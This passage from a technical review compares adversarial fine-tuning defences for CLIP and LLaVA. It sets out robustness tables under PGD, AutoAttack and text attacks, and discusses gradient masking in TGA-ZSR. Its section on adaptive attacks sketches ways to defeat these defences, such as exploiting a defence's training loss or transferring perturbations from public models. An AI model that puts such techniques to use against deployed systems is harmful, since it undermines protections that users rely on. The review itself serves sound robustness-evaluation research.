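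Yu and colleagues set β, the weight of the attention term for clean images, to 0.05 for the PGD and CW tests and to 0.009 for AutoAttack. Since β only affects training, the AutoAttack result must come from a second model, and the paper gives no AutoAttack result for the model tested with PGD and CW. In their ablation, the term weighted by β raised robust accuracy under PGD-100 from 31.7% to 42.0%, but the paper doesn't show that this gain holds under AutoAttack.

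Gradient masking is one possible explanation for the 0.07%, and the method's sensitivity to its settings gives it some support. Yu and colleagues chose β and α, the weight of the attention term for attacked images, by testing on TinyImageNet images held out from training.

| α | β | Robust, validation images (%) | Clean, validation images (%) | Robust, 16 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 64.32 | 75.92 | 40.43 |
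| 0.08 | 0.04 | 47.25 | 76.20 | 37.28 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 64.01 | 77.79 | 41.96 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 58.28 | 76.08 | 40.16 |
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 46.20 | 76.10 | 32.31 |

Raising α, the weight of the penalty on attention shifts, from 0.08 to 0.09 lowered robust accuracy on the validation images by 18 points and clean accuracy by less than two. Such a small change should not make a model so much easier to attack. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the mean over 16 datasets varied by only about 0.1 points between repeated runs at the chosen settings. The drop is easier to explain if some settings make the model hard for PGD to attack without making it robust.

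The size of the PGD steps could hide a weakness of this kind. Yu and colleagues used steps as large as the whole budget, both in training and in the 100-step test. Suppose that t measures the distance from the original image (t = 0) to the edge of the budget (t = 1), and that the correct class leads by a margin of

$$m(t)=2-12\,t\,(1-t)$$

The margin is 2 at both the original image and the edge of the allowed perturbation, but −1 halfway between them, where the model misclassifies the image. PGD jumps from the original image to the edge, where the gradient points back, and then returns to the start. It can repeat this a hundred times without testing the midpoint. AutoAttack's PGD variants shorten their steps and would find the error.

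Overconfidence is a less likely form of masking here, because TGA-ZSR was as robust to CW, which doesn't rely on the cross-entropy, as it was to PGD.

A second possible explanation for the high figures in the TRAG paper is that it omitted FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack needs no gradients, so it could succeed where masked gradients stop the other attacks. But for this explanation to hold, one of the two omitted attacks would have to reduce accuracy from about 38% to almost zero after both PGD variants had failed. The full AutoAttack runs in the QT-AFT paper and by Yu and colleagues showed no such collapse, although they tested differently trained models.

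An error in the evaluation is also possible. Loading the wrong weights would give results close to those of the undefended CLIP, but so would testing a model whose robustness is entirely false. An error confined to AutoAttack would not explain the results under plain PGD, where doubling the test budget to 2/255 cut TGA-ZSR's accuracy from 37.9% to 9.3%, while TeCoA's fell only from 33.8% to 17.9%. The model that Xing and colleagues trained was therefore unusually fragile even under PGD.

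The explanation that fits the most evidence is that TGA-ZSR produces a robust model in some training runs and a falsely robust one in others, depending on the dataset and settings. If Xing and colleagues' stopping rule used PGD to measure robustness, it may have favoured falsely robust models, since they would score well. Accuracies after each of AutoAttack's four attacks would help to settle the question. A collapse under the first PGD variant would suggest that the earlier tests overestimated robustness because their steps were too coarse. A collapse only under Square Attack would suggest that masked gradients had defeated the PGD variants too.

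The dispute over the 0.07% does not much affect how the methods rank. In its own paper, TGA-ZSR led PMG-AFT by 9.6 points under PGD-100 but by only 0.1 points under AutoAttack, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited. In the TRAG paper, TGA-ZSR trailed PMG-AFT by five points at 1/255.

### Budgets larger than in training

Xing and colleagues also tested the models trained at 1/255 against attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. The table gives means over PGD, CW and AutoAttack on the 14 held-out datasets. TGA-ZSR's figures are low partly because they include its near-zero results under AutoAttack.

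| Method, trained at 1/255 | Tested at 1/255 (%) | Tested at 2/255 (%) | Tested at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 33.00 | 17.71 | 4.09 |
| PMG-AFT | 34.87 | 18.31 | 4.00 |
| FARE | 22.08 | 4.74 | 0.64 |
| TGA-ZSR | 25.41 | 6.47 | 0.76 |
| AdvFLYP | 35.61 | 20.07 | 5.87 |
| AdvFLYP with matching terms | 38.39 | 21.69 | 5.93 |

PMG-AFT's advantage over TeCoA shrank from 1.9 points to 0.6 and then disappeared. The gain from adding matching terms to AdvFLYP also fell, from 2.8 points to 1.6 and then to 0.1. Absolute differences shrink as accuracies approach zero, but PMG-AFT's lead also shrank relative to TeCoA's accuracy, from 5.7% at the training budget to slightly below zero at 4/255. The additional images that these terms help the model classify correctly under attack seem to be ones it would misclassify if the attack were slightly stronger.

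AdvFLYP's lead over TeCoA held up better as attacks grew stronger. Without matching terms, AdvFLYP led by 2.6 points at 1/255 and by 1.8 at 4/255, where TeCoA retained only 4.1% accuracy. Web pairs and the contrastive loss therefore helped at budgets where the frozen model did not. The comparison at 4/255 is narrow, though, because about 70% of the accuracy that TeCoA and PMG-AFT retained came from three datasets of everyday objects, Caltech-101, Caltech-256 and STL-10.

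Yu and colleagues averaged results over budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and TGA-ZSR beat PMG-AFT by 1.2 points (20.45% against 19.27%). But if the figures for 1/255 are those of the main PGD-100 test, PMG-AFT did better at the two larger budgets, with a mean of 12.7% against TGA-ZSR's 9.6%. More than half of that difference comes from PCAM, where a high score can mean little. Even so, TGA-ZSR's overall lead came entirely from its results at 1/255, the budget it had trained with.

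By contrast, PMG-AFT kept its lead when the training budget rose along with the test budget. In the TRAG paper, training and testing at 4/255 gave a robust accuracy of 17.6% for PMG-AFT and 14.0% for TeCoA, several times what the models trained at 1/255 retained, although the datasets and attacks differ. Raising the training budget from 1/255 to 4/255 also lowered mean clean accuracy, from 59.6% to 42.0% for PMG-AFT and from 56.3% to 37.5% for TeCoA. TRAG's fell less, from 63.7% to 54.6%. A frozen model can reduce this loss, but it doesn't replace training at the larger budget.

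### Attacks on text and on both inputs

Fine-tuning normally leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged, so it doesn't protect the encoder against altered text. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* tested this under three attacks with image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval on Flickr30k, using the ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on captioned web images. BERT-Attack replaces caption words with substitutes proposed by a language model. Sep-Attack alters images and texts separately, and Co-Attack coordinates the two changes.

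Each image-to-text retrieval score in the table is the average of how often a correct caption ranked first and how often one ranked in the top ten, both as percentages. The scores for clean inputs and the image-only PGD attack come from the same paper's main retrieval results, averaged the same way.

| Method | Clean | Image PGD | BERT-Attack | Sep-Attack | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 81.1 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 26.1 | 51.7 |
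| PMG-AFT | 85.8 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 31.4 | 58.1 |
| FARE | 87.8 | 68.7 | 53.2 | 33.5 | 55.4 |
| TGA-ZSR | 85.6 | 65.0 | 46.9 | 28.5 | 53.7 |
| QT-AFT | 88.8 | 70.2 | 51.5 | 33.8 | 58.9 |
| AGFT | 86.7 | 71.7 | 49.8 | 35.0 | 59.0 |
| AdvFLYP | 85.9 | 69.4 | 48.2 | 31.5 | 58.1 |
| TRAG | 89.2 | 73.7 | 54.2 | 35.4 | 61.8 |

BERT-Attack, which changes a few words, hurt every model more than image PGD did. PMG-AFT lost 39 points under BERT-Attack and 17 under image PGD. Every method with a frozen model still beat TeCoA in all five columns, but under BERT-Attack that advantage probably comes from matching images and captions better in general. PMG-AFT led TeCoA by 5.4 points under BERT-Attack, close to its lead of 4.7 on clean inputs and well below the 8.8 under image PGD.

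The methods that keep image features close to the original, by matching them or penalising their drift, did best against altered text. FARE was three points behind AGFT under image PGD but more than three ahead under BERT-Attack. This makes sense because the text encoder still produces the embeddings that the original image encoder was trained to match, so an image encoder that has drifted less keeps more of its original margin when a caption changes.

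The paper reports no scores for the original CLIP under the three attacks, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made the model more or less robust to altered text. Co-Attack did less damage than BERT-Attack, although it alters the image as well as the text. Its changes to the text must have been weaker, so the columns are not in order of increasing difficulty.

Attacks on LLaVA are another held-out test, because they aim to spoil the language model's answer, and fine-tuning the image encoder did not involve that goal. The TRAG paper used a single PGD variant at 2/255 as well as the combined attack. On COCO captions under the single attack, FARE scored 39 CIDEr points above TeCoA, and PMG-AFT scored slightly below TeCoA. The combined attack produced the same pattern. The combined attack is not always the harder test, since every encoder scored higher under it than under the single attack on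 VQAv2.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, argue that FARE performs poorly against attacks aimed at the link between images and texts. Their method, DAFT, matches the frozen model's features for clean images, as FARE does, and adds a contrastive loss that moves an attacked image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They put the resulting encoder into LLaVA without further training and report more robust captions and answers at 2/255 than with earlier methods.

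The test uses a new loss but keeps the usual distance measure. It may also be weaker than a white-box attack. The description of the paper's example images suggests that the researchers attacked LLaVA with its original encoder and then swapped in the fine-tuned ones. If so, the perturbations were not tailored to the encoders being tested, and some may have failed for that reason alone.

### Adaptive attacks

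An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. The attacker studies how the defence works and chooses the loss, step size and starting points accordingly. For example, if a defence adds random noise to each image, the attacker can average the gradient over many noisy copies. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, because the attacker may run a standard procedure such as PGD with default settings.

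Methods that discard the auxiliary branch after training produce an ordinary CLIP with different weights, and gradients pass through it normally. Standard white-box attacks are therefore a more reliable test of PMG-AFT or FARE than of a defence that filters its inputs. For most methods, accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack differs only slightly, which supports this.

An attacker can use a defense's training loss to find its weaknesses. An attack on TGA-ZSR could make the image resemble a wrong class without changing the attention map for the correct one. An attacker could get past masked gradients by starting from perturbations that fool TeCoA or the original CLIP, both publicly available. An attack on TRAG could shift the embedding in the directions that the loss penalizes least. The main experiments in the PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR, AdvFLYP and TRAG papers include no attack of this kind.

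The lack of adaptive-attack testing is serious for TGA-ZSR, because its standard results already conflict. An adaptive attack would probably lower robust accuracy less for the other three, but nobody has measured the drop. Such testing is most needed for defences that keep several branches in use, such as ZePAD.
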